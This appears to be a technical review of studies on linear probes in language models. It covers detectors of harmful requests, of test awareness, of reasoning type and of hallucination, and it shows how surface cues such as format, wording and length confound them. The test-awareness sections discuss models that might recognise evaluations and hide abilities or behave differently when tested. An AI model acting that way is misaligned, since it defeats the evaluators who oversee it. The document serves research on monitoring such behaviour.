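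The study covers Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. For each prompt, the researchers fed the activation at the last token to a support vector machine, which is trained to maximize the margin, like the probes in Kumar and colleagues' proof. The prompts came from seven harmful and five harmless datasets, with at most 500 from each.

On held-out prompts from the datasets used in training, accuracy was mostly above 99%. On harmful datasets the probe had not seen, it fell sharply, in some cases to about zero. The table shows percentages for one combination of datasets. The probe was trained on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and BeaverTailsEval, a set of harmful prompts, and the new dataset was AdvBench, which contains only harmful instructions. The last column shows how often the model itself recognized AdvBench prompts as harmful when asked to answer "Yes" or "No".

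| Model | Probe, familiar datasets | Probe, AdvBench | Model asked directly, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.6 | 34.2 | 99.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 41.7 | 99.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.6 | 43.4 | 99.4 |

Because AdvBench has no harmless prompts, accuracy on it is the share of prompts that the probe flags as harmful. A probe that labels everything harmless scores 0%, so a score near zero does not mean that the probe ranks prompts in reverse. Suppose that harmful training prompts score around 3 and harmless ones around −3, with the boundary at 0. If the harmful prompts in a new dataset all score −1, the probe misses every one of them but still ranks them above the harmless prompts, so the AUROC is 1. Some of the collapse could therefore come from a misplaced threshold, which is still a failure for anyone who has to set the threshold before seeing the new prompts.

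When asked directly about harm, the models classified requests from two harmless and two harmful datasets correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time, so an inability to tell these requests apart doesn't explain the probes' failures. But asking a model about harm may lead it to compute a judgment that it otherwise wouldn't compute, or wouldn't compute at the token where the probe reads. The four datasets also don't include the altered prompts described next, so these results don't show how well the models would judge those prompts.

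### Three tests of what the probes learned

Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on counts of words and short word sequences. These scored between 0.84 and 1.00, often close to the probes. Wording is therefore nearly enough to separate the classes in many of the datasets, but the probes may not use the same cues as these classifiers, even where their scores are equal.

Even probes on first-layer activations, where the model has done very little processing, reached 94.2% to 97.9% on familiar datasets. This is further evidence that the task is easy, but not that a probe on a later layer solves it in an equally simple way.

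To separate harm from wording, the second test used a language model to replace the dangerous words in the harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure. The new prompts were harmless, but the probe classified only 24.4% of them correctly and still flagged about three quarters as harmful.

For the third test, a language model reworded the harmless versions. The probe's accuracy on them rose to 82.7%, and a probe with a hidden layer reached 90.2%.

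Wang and colleagues also tried XSTest, a dataset of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a running program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these. Together, the results give four combinations of wording and harm:

| Prompts | Harmful? | Alarming words | Phrasing of the harmful dataset | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | yes | about 99% |
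| Dangerous words replaced | no | mostly removed | yes | 75.6% |
| Replaced, then reworded | no | mostly removed | changed | 17.3% |
| XSTest | no | yes | no | 40–80% |

A probe for harmfulness would flag only the first row. Replacing the dangerous words lowered the share by about 23 points, and rewording lowered it by another 58, which suggests that phrasing mattered more than individual words. XSTest shows that alarming words can trigger the probe even without that phrasing.

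These results are strong evidence against the probes as they were trained, but the second test is harsher than it appears. The rewriting instructions called for substitutes that sound or look like the originals, such as "book" for "bomb". Such a substitute can begin with the same letters or even the same token, and the rest of the sentence still fits the dangerous word better. People also misspell words on purpose to get past filters. A model trained on many such attempts might reasonably represent the odd sentence as a disguised harmful request, and the probe would then be detecting something close to harm. Substitutes that do not resemble the originals would avoid this problem.

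The third test has a related weakness. The language model was told to reword the prompts so that they made sense and flowed naturally, so it may have smoothed out the odd substitutions as well as changing the phrasing. That would make the new prompts more plainly harmless. Rewording the original harmful prompts too would help separate the effect of phrasing from that of content. If the probe also missed those, phrasing would be the likely cause.

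*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes rely on vocabulary and so flag harmless prompts that contain sensitive biology terms. In *The Illusion of Intent* (2026), removing highly predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the remaining text still separated the two classes, but the probe usually scored harmless prompts above harmful ones. The harmful prompts may have lost so many words that what remained scored lower than an ordinary harmless request.

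Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, partly because three kinds of classifier failed in the same way. But all three learned from the same kind of data, which didn't penalize them for relying on phrasing. *The Illusion of Intent* proposes training on pairs of prompts that share their vocabulary but differ in intent, and in a small pilot study this made probes considerably more robust on such pairs. If the result holds up, the failures are due more to the datasets than to probes.

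### Questions and commands

One difference in phrasing could explain much of the pattern. Alpaca consists mostly of commands and BeaverTailsEval mostly of questions, so a probe trained on them could learn to treat questions as harmful and commands as harmless. It would then miss AdvBench, whose prompts are all commands, and flag XSTest, whose prompts are mostly questions. This explanation is an inference from the form of the datasets. The probes still flagged 34% to 43% of AdvBench, so question form cannot be the only cue.

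Other combinations have the same flaw. The Forbidden Question Set, another harmful dataset, has 30 questions for each of 13 kinds of misuse, according to the source code of PyRIT, a toolkit for testing AI systems. Many of the questions begin with "How can I" or "Can you", so pairing them with Alpaca would again make question form a cue for harm. Question form would instead become a cue for harmlessness if AdvBench were paired with harmless trivia questions.

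A study that trained on both harmful and harmless commands got much better results. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted a linear direction to 100 prompts from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca, after removing the punctuation at the end of each prompt. He tested it on 12 small models, including four whose ability to refuse had been removed. The table gives the average AUROC for new prompts, including prompts from two harmful datasets not used in the fitting, HarmBench and JailbreakBench.

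| Harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

Here the alarming words in XSTest did not mislead the probe, and the lowest AUROC for any single model on a new harmful dataset was 0.941. These scores are evidence against the claim that probes on harmful requests cannot generalize. However, AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold, so it can be high even when accuracy, which Wang and colleagues report, is low. With the threshold set on the test data so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 79.7% of harmful ones. WildGuard, a language model trained specifically to judge prompts, caught 99.6%.

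The result does not rule out surface cues either. Llorente-Saguer compared the direction with a random one and with a measure of how predictable the text is, but not with word counts, and the three harmful datasets probably share much of their vocabulary. Alpaca includes some questions and AdvBench none, so a direction fitted to them could score questions as less harmful. This may have raised the scores on XSTest, and it could lower those in the study by Wang and colleagues. It would explain little of the success against Alpaca, because most harmless prompts there are commands too. A stricter test would use XSTest's unsafe prompts, which closely resemble the safe ones in wording and form.

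### A contest between 37 text features

The studies above compare existing datasets, which differ in many ways at once. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a more controlled experiment in 2026. It tests which of two features a classifier learns when both predict the label perfectly, as tense and "yesterday" did in the first section.

The 37 features include the language of a text, whether it consists of questions, whether it gives commands, its tone, whether it contains false claims, and whether it gives harmful advice. A language model wrote passages for all four combinations of each pair of features, which was possible for 663 of the 666 pairs. To test harmfulness against language, for example, one would train a classifier to separate harmful advice in Spanish from harmless advice in English, then test it on harmless advice in Spanish and harmful advice in English to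 see which feature it learned. Each pair was run twice, once with the correlation reversed, for a total of 1,326 contests. Both sides of every pair drew on the same pool of topics.

A probe on the average activation of Qwen3-1.7B mostly followed the feature that changes the activations more, as the first section's calculation for tense and "yesterday" predicts. That calculation assumed that the two features have perpendicular directions. A probe along the line between the two class averages follows the larger effect even if the directions overlap, because its margin on the test passages depends on the difference between the squared sizes of the two effects.

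Each feature's strength can therefore be expressed as a single number, like a chess rating. These numbers correctly predicted the winner in 96.5% of held-out pairs. The strongest features included the language of the text and "leetspeak", in which digits replace some letters. The weakest included harmfulness, lying, flattery of the user's opinions and references to being an AI. The ranking for probes was almost the same on four other models, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. Since harmfulness ranks so low, question form would probably beat it, which fits the explanation for the failures on AdvBench.

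Making the weaker feature more blatant, for example by making every sentence of a passage an outrageous lie, hardly helped. Such changes moved the probes by 0.22 log-odds on average, while the clear contests had margins of 5 to 20, and only one of 663 contests changed its winner. Naming the intended feature in an instruction before the passage did not help probes much either, though it did help when the whole model was retrained.

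Adding one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the intended feature, was more effective. Classifiers then also got the remaining combination right in 69% of cases. Most failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying, so even this remedy may not be enough for the properties that matter most for monitoring.

AI agents did most of the work on the experiment, working from a human's ideas, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but puts the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%. The main worry is the process that generated the passages, which the author only spot-checked.

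The ranking also may not apply directly to detectors of harmful requests. The passages contain harmful advice rather than requests for it, and averaging over all tokens favours features that are visible throughout a text, such as being written in Spanish. On a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, harmfulness became more competitive, although this was clearer for retrained models than for probes. A perfect correlation is also the worst case, since real data usually contain some exceptions.

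### When probes resist misleading words

Probes do not always follow the wording. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained them to predict what a query requires of an AI system that can use tools. There are three yes-or-no properties:

- Source: does the answer need information from outside the query and the model's own knowledge?
- Transformation: does it need calculation, comparison or other processing?
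- World effect: does the request change something, such as making a booking?

The probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. They were trained on 1,600 queries, half of them from benchmarks and similar sources. The other half came in groups of eight that shared a scenario, with one query for each combination of the three properties, so a probe could not infer the label from the topic of these queries. On 920 ordinary test queries, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B got all three properties right 94.0% of the time. The best text-only baseline got 86.0%, so here too the wording alone was usually enough to predict the labels.

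Choo and colleagues then tested 220 queries whose wording suggests the wrong answer. One mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests checking an inventory, but the requested number is already in the query. The table gives percent accuracy on the property each query was designed to obscure. E5 is a sentence-embedding model, and the second baseline uses letter sequences as well as word counts.

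| Method | Source (77 queries) | Transformation (70) | World effect (73) | All (220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 61.0 | 44.3 | 79.5 | 61.8 |
| Word and letter sequences | 64.9 | 44.3 | 76.7 | 62.3 |
| E5 sentence vectors | 55.8 | 55.7 | 75.3 | 62.3 |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7 | 67.1 | 97.3 | 79.1 |

The probe beats every baseline on every property, so it must use something that they do not capture. Misleading words still lowered its accuracy on all three properties together from 94.0% to 60.5%, and on Source it beat the best baseline by six queries out of 77. The probe did best on World effect, which is also the property closest to the wording, because the researchers labelled it by the literal verbs in the query. "Find a hotel" counts as a request for information even if the user plainly wants to book one. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that language models generated and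 screened the misleading queries and that stylistic shortcuts may remain in the training data.

For ordinary queries, asking the model directly gave the opposite result from the one for harmful requests. With definitions and four worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B named all three properties correctly for only 68.0% of the queries, 26 points below the probe. One likely reason is that its developers had trained it to recognize harmful requests, but it had to learn the study's three categories from a single prompt, while the probe had 1,600 labelled examples. A model's own answers are therefore a useful check on a harmfulness probe, but a probe can do better than they do.

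## Benchmark format in probes for test awareness and reasoning type

Developers test language models before release, but the results are useful only if the models behave the same way with real users. A model that recognized a test might hide a dangerous ability or behave unusually well. Asking a model whether it is being tested doesn't show whether it had already recognized the test, because the question itself suggests one. Researchers have therefore trained probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary users' prompts.

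In datasets for test-awareness probes, as in those for harmful requests, the two classes usually come from different sources. The test prompts come from benchmarks, which are often multiple-choice, and the user prompts come from collections of real chats, so a probe can tell them apart by their layout. Probes for reasoning type can have an extreme form of the same problem, where all the examples of a given type come from one benchmark.

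### The original claim

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, probed Llama 3.3 70B for test awareness. They built each probe by subtracting the average activation for "deployment" examples from the average for "testing" examples. In their simplest training set, both texts in a pair contain the same question, such as whether the model is aware of being evaluated, and only the answer differs.

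Nguyen and colleagues built probes from six training sets at all 80 layers. For each set, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on stages_oversight, a separate collection of test and user prompts. These scores ranged from 0.642 to 0.829. The probe from the simple question pairs scored 0.816 and transferred best to other datasets. It also classified most prompts as tests in three of four datasets designed to check models for deception, including every prompt in one. The researchers concluded that such checks may already look artificial to models.

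They tested two surface cues, prompt length (AUROC 0.584) and the number of special characters (0.598), and concluded from the results that the probe does not simply exploit spurious correlations. But neither baseline uses the words in the prompt. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a word-count classifier on 400 stages_oversight prompts that reached 0.993 on held-out prompts. Words such as "choice" indicated a test, and words such as "write" and "message" indicated a user. The test prompts in this collection are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the others are real requests.

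The word-count classifier had an advantage over the probe because it learned from labelled prompts of the same kind. The classifier's score therefore shows only that any direction related to the multiple-choice format could do well, not which cue the probe used. The probe's mistakes also suggest that it relied on format. Nguyen and colleagues found that it misclassified some user requests that resemble benchmark problems, such as a request to find the three least common values in a list.

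### Crossing context with format

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated context from format with a 2×2 design like the one for tense and "yesterday". Context is whether a prompt comes from a test or a user, and format is whether it is laid out like a benchmark question. The model was Llama 3.1 8B. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, as in earlier work, while the paired probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows the percentage of each kind that the probes classified as tests.

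| Prompts | Context | Format | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | test | benchmark | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Conversational test items | test | casual | MuTual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests | user | casual | ShareGPT | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reformatted user requests | user | benchmark | ShareGPT, rewritten by a language model | 94.5 | 7.2 |

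Length could have been another cue, since the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median user request 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drew an equal number of user requests from each range, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind. All of the standard probe's training data was matched this way, but the conversational test items remained shorter and the reformatted requests slightly longer.

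The 94.5% is strong evidence that the standard probe relies on format. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone without changing their layout left the share classified as tests at about 0%, so formal language was not the cue. The result was nearly the same at every reported layer from 8 to 31. However, it depended on removing answers that the language model had filled in for some of the rewritten prompts. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests.

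The 0% on conversational test items is less damaging. MuTual is a benchmark for reasoning about dialogues, but Devbunova used only the first turn of each dialogue. An isolated line of conversation gives a model little reason to suspect a test, so a good probe for test awareness might also score 0% here.

### Context or source

Training on all four kinds of prompt cut the error on reformatted requests from 94.5% to 7.2%. Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned context. However, every user prompt originally came from ShareGPT and no test prompt did, so a probe that recognizes ShareGPT material would get the same results. The reformatted requests keep ShareGPT's topics. They are also the only prompts the rewriting model produced, so its style is another cue. The held-out prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, so they can't show which rule the probe learned.

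Another of Devbunova's results suggests that the paired probe learned to recognize a text's source. Both probes classified 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks, and labelled none of them as tests. A probe that recognizes tests in any format should have labelled some of them as tests, but one that had learned to distinguish MuTual from ShareGPT would not be expected to. The result is hard to attribute to a lack of clues in the text that the harmful requests came from a test and not a real user, because lines of everyday conversation lack such clues too, and the paired probe classified 100% of those as tests.

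A stronger experiment would also use the same language model to rewrite benchmark questions as casual messages, so that the model's style appears under both labels. It would then test the probe on benchmarks and chat collections not used in training.

### Paired prompts

Researchers can keep differences in source out of the training data by giving the same task twice and changing only the description of who is asking. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* with 16 pairs of prompts. One version might begin "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They averaged the difference in activations between the two versions to get a direction for each layer.

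They tested these directions on six models, using 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and 100 from WildChat, a collection of user chats. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for every model, while random directions stayed close to 0.5. The directions therefore still separate the two sets when they are derived from prompts matched in content and style, which is better evidence than the standard probe provides.

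The MASK and WildChat prompts still differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge. Text about evaluators probably shares vocabulary and tone with exam questions, so a direction based on the word "evaluator" may also respond to exam-like text. On one model, Nemotron3-49B, averaging over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle and late layers, so the direction there ranked the user prompts as more test-like than the benchmark prompts. Heidari and colleagues note that the direction's sign depends on the benchmark, which should not happen with a genuine detector of tests.

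They also added the directions to the models' activations, and another language model scored the resulting answers from 0 to 3 for signs of awareness of being tested. The average score rose by up to about 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. The directions are therefore related to evaluation, but one based on the phrase "AI evaluator" could make a model write about evaluators even if the model doesn't use that direction to recognize a test.

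Without this intervention, the directions hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. The rank correlations were below 0.19 and mostly no higher than those for random directions. These values look worse than they are, because few answers showed any awareness. If a share p of the answers has a positive score and differences among the positive scores are ignored, then

correlation = (AUROC − 0.5) · √(12p(1 − p))

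For Qwen3-32B, p is 5.3%, so a perfect ranking would give a correlation of only 0.39. The observed maximum of 0.188 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74 if it has the expected sign. But random directions reached 0.134, an AUROC of about 0.67, so the advantage over them is small.

### A label from the model itself

A prompt's source doesn't show whether the model recognized the prompt as a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, therefore trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to an answer whenever it believes it is being tested. They first trained the model on invented documents about a family of models that behave this way, then trained it to stop discussing tests and the symbol in its written reasoning. Each prompt can then be labeled by whether the model's answer contains the symbol.

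The model produced the symbol on 99.7% of questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but on only 5.0% of HarmBench prompts and 14.8% of WildChat prompts. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3%, and telling it that it was not lowered the rate to below 1% on every dataset where this was tried. The symbol therefore largely tracks the concept of evaluation, but when the model isn't told whether it is being evaluated, it relies mostly on cues typical of test questions.

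For this reason, a probe that responds to format may still be partly right. If a user pastes in an exam question, a probe that classifies it as a test is wrong about the prompt's source but may be right about how the model interprets it. Supporting a claim about the model's awareness, though, requires comparing the probe's output with the model's own response, as Donnelly and colleagues did.

They tested how well each of ten probes separated prompts with the symbol from prompts without it. Both kinds of prompt came from the same dataset, so the probes could not use the source to tell them apart. The probes came from the original Qwen model, which had not learned to use the symbol. The table gives the AUROC just before the model starts to reason, for a direction from paired prompts and for the probe with the best median score. The paired prompts come from the same earlier study that Heidari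 and colleagues followed. The best probe was trained on reasoning in which the original model mentioned tests.

| Dataset | Paired prompts | Best probe |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| BBH | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 |

The first word of the prompt explains the high scores on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Each prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. On the other datasets, the direction from paired prompts does no better than guessing. The best probe's result on WildChat is more encouraging, but it does not hold on EvalAwareBench or Triggers, both designed to study test awareness.

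Retraining the model could have made the original directions obsolete, but this is unlikely to fully explain the failure, because adding the paired-prompt direction to the retrained model's activations still raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%. The direction can therefore influence whether the model produces the symbol without detecting when it will. These results come from one specially trained model, so the failure may not be general.

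### Different wording, different direction

A direction from paired prompts also depends on how the researcher words the pairs. Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, placed them around identical tasks, and computed a direction for each of the 36 combinations. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.3749 for directions from different wordings.

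Some of those different wordings share either the test description or the deployment description, which raises the average. Noël reports that 27.3% of the variance in the directions is common to all wordings, 39.9% is specific to the test description and 31.5% to the deployment description. Each combination shares its test description with 5 of the other 35 and its deployment description with another 5, so the expected average is

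0.273 + (5/35) · 0.399 + (5/35) · 0.315 ≈ 0.375

This matches the measured value and implies a similarity of about 0.27 for directions that share neither description. That is still far above zero, the expected value for random directions, so the wordings share a component. This component might represent evaluation or something that often accompanies it, such as a formal tone.

The wording matters especially when researchers compare models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, reports that test awareness, as measured by probes, increases with size across 15 models. Manek later found the opposite trend. Noël could produce either result with four sizes of Qwen2.5 by changing the wording. The correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size was positive for 21 wordings and negative for 15. When the test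 was described as a monitored trial, the correlation was +0.94 if the contrasting prompt described an AI agent in the middle of a job, and −0.82 if it described a private chat.

A correlation over four models is usually little more than noise. But when Noël split the scoring prompts into halves, the trends from the two halves correlated at 0.78 across wordings, so each wording has a fairly stable trend. Two other model families also gave trends in both directions. Correcting for the advantage of picking the best layer lowered the correlation found by Chaudhary and colleagues only slightly, from 0.600 to 0.561, but how much their result depends on their wording is untested.

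Noël also created directions without consistent information about testing, by randomly swapping which text in each of Manek's pairs counted as the test. The score was the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer. These directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, so researchers need to compare a score with this baseline as well as with 0.5. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models needs about nine wordings, if the true differences between models are as large as the published ones.

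### Three types of reasoning at 100%

The philosopher Charles Peirce illustrated deduction, induction and abduction by rearranging three sentences about beans:

| Type | Given | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans from this bag are white. These beans are from this bag. | These beans are white. |
| Induction | These beans are from this bag. These beans are white. | All the beans from this bag are white. |
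| Abduction | All the beans from this bag are white. These beans are white. | These beans are from this bag. |

A deductive conclusion must be true if the given sentences are. Induction generalizes from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether Qwen3-14B represents deduction, induction and abduction differently. They took 250 tasks for each type of reasoning, using a different benchmark for each: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, the science questions of ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type with 100% accuracy.

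The probe can achieve this score just by recognizing the benchmark, so the score is not evidence that the model represents types of reasoning. One cue is the number of answer options, which is two in αNLI and four in the others. Accuracy was still near-perfect when only LogiQA and ARC were compared, so other differences, such as vocabulary, are also enough to identify the benchmark.

Probe accuracy was near chance in the early layers and rose with depth. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, and every prompt ends with the same words, "Your reasoning and answer:", so that token's vector is the same for every task before the first layer. Any information about the task, including which benchmark it came from, has to reach that token from earlier ones as the model processes the prompt. The rise in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is working out what kind of reasoning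 a task needs.

### What residualization removes

To measure the effect of format, Sahoo and colleagues used residualization. They described each task by a list of features, f, containing the benchmark it came from, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. A regression then predicted the activation h from these features, and a new probe received only what the prediction left over:

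ĥ = Bf + c
r = h − ĥ

Here B and c are fitted to the data, and r is the residual. The new probe's accuracy was about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Sahoo and colleagues concluded that format explains the entire separation.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because "comes from LogiQA" and "is deductive" describe the same tasks. Subtracting everything the benchmark predicts therefore also subtracts everything the reasoning type predicts linearly. Suppose one number in the activation recorded the type as 1 for deduction, 2 for induction and 3 for abduction. Ordinary regression would predict this number exactly from the benchmark, leaving a residual of 0 for every task. A probe on the residuals would do no better than chance, even though the model had encoded the reasoning type perfectly.

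The same happens however the activations encode the type. Ordinary regression on the benchmark leaves residuals that average zero for each benchmark, and hence for each reasoning type. *LEACE* (2023), a study of how to erase concepts from activations, proves that no linear classifier can then do better in training than a constant guess:

1. The usual training losses are convex, so the average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at the class's average score.
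2. A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score for the class's average activation.
3. All classes have the same average activation, so this score is the same for all of them.
4. The probe's loss is therefore no lower than that of a classifier that gives every example this one score.

Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and so leaves a small remainder. With the benchmark as the only feature, 250 tasks per type and a penalty of 1, the remainder is 1/251, or about 0.4%, of each type's distance from the overall average. In practice, one would expect accuracy near chance whatever the original probe had learned. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the benchmark may remove genuine information, and suggest regressing on option count and response length alone.

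Residualization can work when the cue and the label overlap only partly. Take two balanced classes, with the intended property z and the cue s each coded as +1 or −1 and a correlation of ρ between them. If part of the activation is a·z + c·s, then regressing on s leaves

a·(z − ρs)

The variance of this remainder is a²(1 − ρ²). When the correlation ρ is 0.5, 75% of the property's own variance remains, and when it is 0.9, 19% remains. When the cue and the label coincide, ρ is 1 and none of it remains.

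### The option count and the steering test

Sahoo and colleagues also trained a classifier on the number of answer options alone. They interpret its accuracy of 33.3% as confirmation that the number is an easily exploited cue, but always guessing the same type would score just as well. The best rule would answer "abduction" for every task with two options and either of the other types for every task with four. It would get all 250 abductive tasks and 250 of the other 500 right, or 66.7%. The reported figure therefore points to a mistake, perhaps in how the option counts were stored. If so, the same mistake could have affected the residualization, although including the benchmark would have removed the label anyway.

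Their steering test does not depend on residualization. They reran tasks that the model had answered wrongly, adding the difference between two reasoning types' average activations at layer 32. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. Five of the random directions did at least as well, so p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

The random directions are a valuable control, since without them the 40.0% might have looked like proof that the direction matters. But the test used at most 15 tasks, so the difference from the random directions is about one answer, and the test can't rule out a moderate effect. The share of wrong answers corrected is also an indirect measure of whether the model has switched to another type of reasoning.

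They also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases. They regard this as only slightly above chance (33.3%) and as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks. With about 750 tasks, however, chance alone would almost never produce a figure that high. The excess could reflect real differences in reasoning or just differences in vocabulary between the benchmarks.

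### Separating reasoning type from benchmark

A better test would include every reasoning type in every source. Sahoo and colleagues suggest using benchmarks with a uniform format, or probing for different kinds of reasoning within LogiQA. The tasks could match as closely as Peirce's three bean arguments, which use the same sentences, so word counts and length would not reveal the reasoning type. Researchers could write many such sets of arguments on different subjects, give every question four options, and test the probe on subjects not used in training.

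One cue would remain, because only the inductive argument about the beans ends with a sentence that starts with "All". Deductions can also have general conclusions, as in "All beagles are dogs, and all dogs are mammals, so all beagles are mammals", so the data should include some of those. Existing benchmarks could also work if each reasoning type had at least two, with the probe trained on one and tested on another.

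A probe that passed these tests would show that the activations encode which kind of problem the prompt poses. To show that the model also solves the three kinds differently, researchers would need to repeat the steering test with hundreds of tasks and measure how the reasoning changes.

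## Answer length in hallucination detectors

A researcher can match test prompts and user prompts for length before training a probe, as Devbunova did. This is harder when the text to classify is a language model's own answer, as in hallucination detection, because the length depends on the model. A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false, or that the documents supplied with the question do not support. A detector uses the model's activations or output probabilities to predict whether an answer is a hallucination. Wrong answers are often longer than right ones, so a detector that only measures length can do fairly well.

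Length can become a cue in two ways. Models may write more when they are wrong, or the labeling rule may mark long answers wrong more often. In the second case, length predicts the label even if it is unrelated to whether the answer is true.

### A labelling rule that penalizes long answers

Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so many researchers compare each answer with a reference answer using ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap designed for summaries. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. If this series has c words, the answer m and the reference n, precision is c/m, recall is c/n, and the two combine into

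F1 = 2c / (m + n)

A common rule counts an answer as wrong if its F1 is below 0.3.

Suppose the reference is "Robert Downey Jr." An answer of exactly these three words scores 6/6 = 1. A correct 30-word answer that includes the same name scores 6/33 ≈ 0.18, and the rule marks it as wrong. The length limit for this reference is 17 words. In general, an answer that contains the whole reference passes only if it is at most 5⅔ times as long as the reference.

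A 100-word answer would therefore need a reference of at least 18 words to score 0.3, while references in question-answering datasets are mostly names, dates and short phrases. This explains why Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), whether or not they were correct. In one of the study's examples, a 12-word sentence that correctly dates *Pride and Prejudice* to 1813 scores 2/13 ≈ 0.15 against the reference "1813". The rule also accepts some wrong answers, such as "23 episodes", which scores 0.5 when the right answer is "24 episodes".

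Such mistakes do the most harm when the detector shares the rule's bias. Suppose a dataset has 50 short and 50 long answers, half of each true, and a rule labels the short ones correctly but marks every long one as wrong. Length is unrelated to truth, so a detector that measures only length has an AUROC of 0.5 against the correct labels. Against the rule's labels, it scores 0.83. A perfect detector of false answers also scores 0.83, because the rule marks the 25 long true answers as wrong, so AUROC on the rule's labels can't distinguish the two detectors.

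Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that labelling errors systematically favour some detectors when the errors depend on the same feature as the detectors' scores. Errors unrelated to a detector's scores pull its AUROC towards 0.5 without systematically favouring any detector. They tested eight detection methods with seven labelling rules, on four models and four datasets. Counting tokens or characters was competitive with the real detectors when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but ranked last when a language model judged the answers.

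One of the affected methods multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token of its answer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.73 for 3 tokens and 0.04 for 30, so a long answer looks uncertain even when the model was equally sure of every token. The eight methods also included linear probes trained on the activation at the answer's last token. Their performance relative to the other methods varied greatly with the labelling rule, but this does not show that the probes used length.

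Santilli and colleagues recommend using a language model as the judge, because such judges agreed best with four annotators who each rated the same 450 answers. Using recall alone would also remove the penalty, because recall, c/n, does not depend on the answer's length, but a model could then pass by listing several guesses.

### Length against the detectors

*The Illusion of Progress* compared hallucination detectors with simple measures of length, using answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to about 11,600 questions. The questions came from NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD. Some of the detectors use activations, but none was trained on labelled answers, so the results apply to trained probes only by analogy.

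- Perplexity measures how improbable the model found the tokens of its answer, on average.
- Length-normalized entropy does something similar for ten sampled answers.
- Semantic entropy groups the ten answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups.
- Eigenscore measures how much the activations of the sampled answers differ.
- eRank estimates how many directions the activations of a single answer occupy.

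The table gives each detector's correlation with answer length and its average AUROC when GPT-4o mini judged the answers. The prompts for these AUROCs included five examples of short answers.

| Detector | Correlation with length, Llama | Correlation with length, Mistral | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.84 | −0.42 | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.31 | −0.75 | 0.759 | 0.659 |
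| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.773 | 0.732 |
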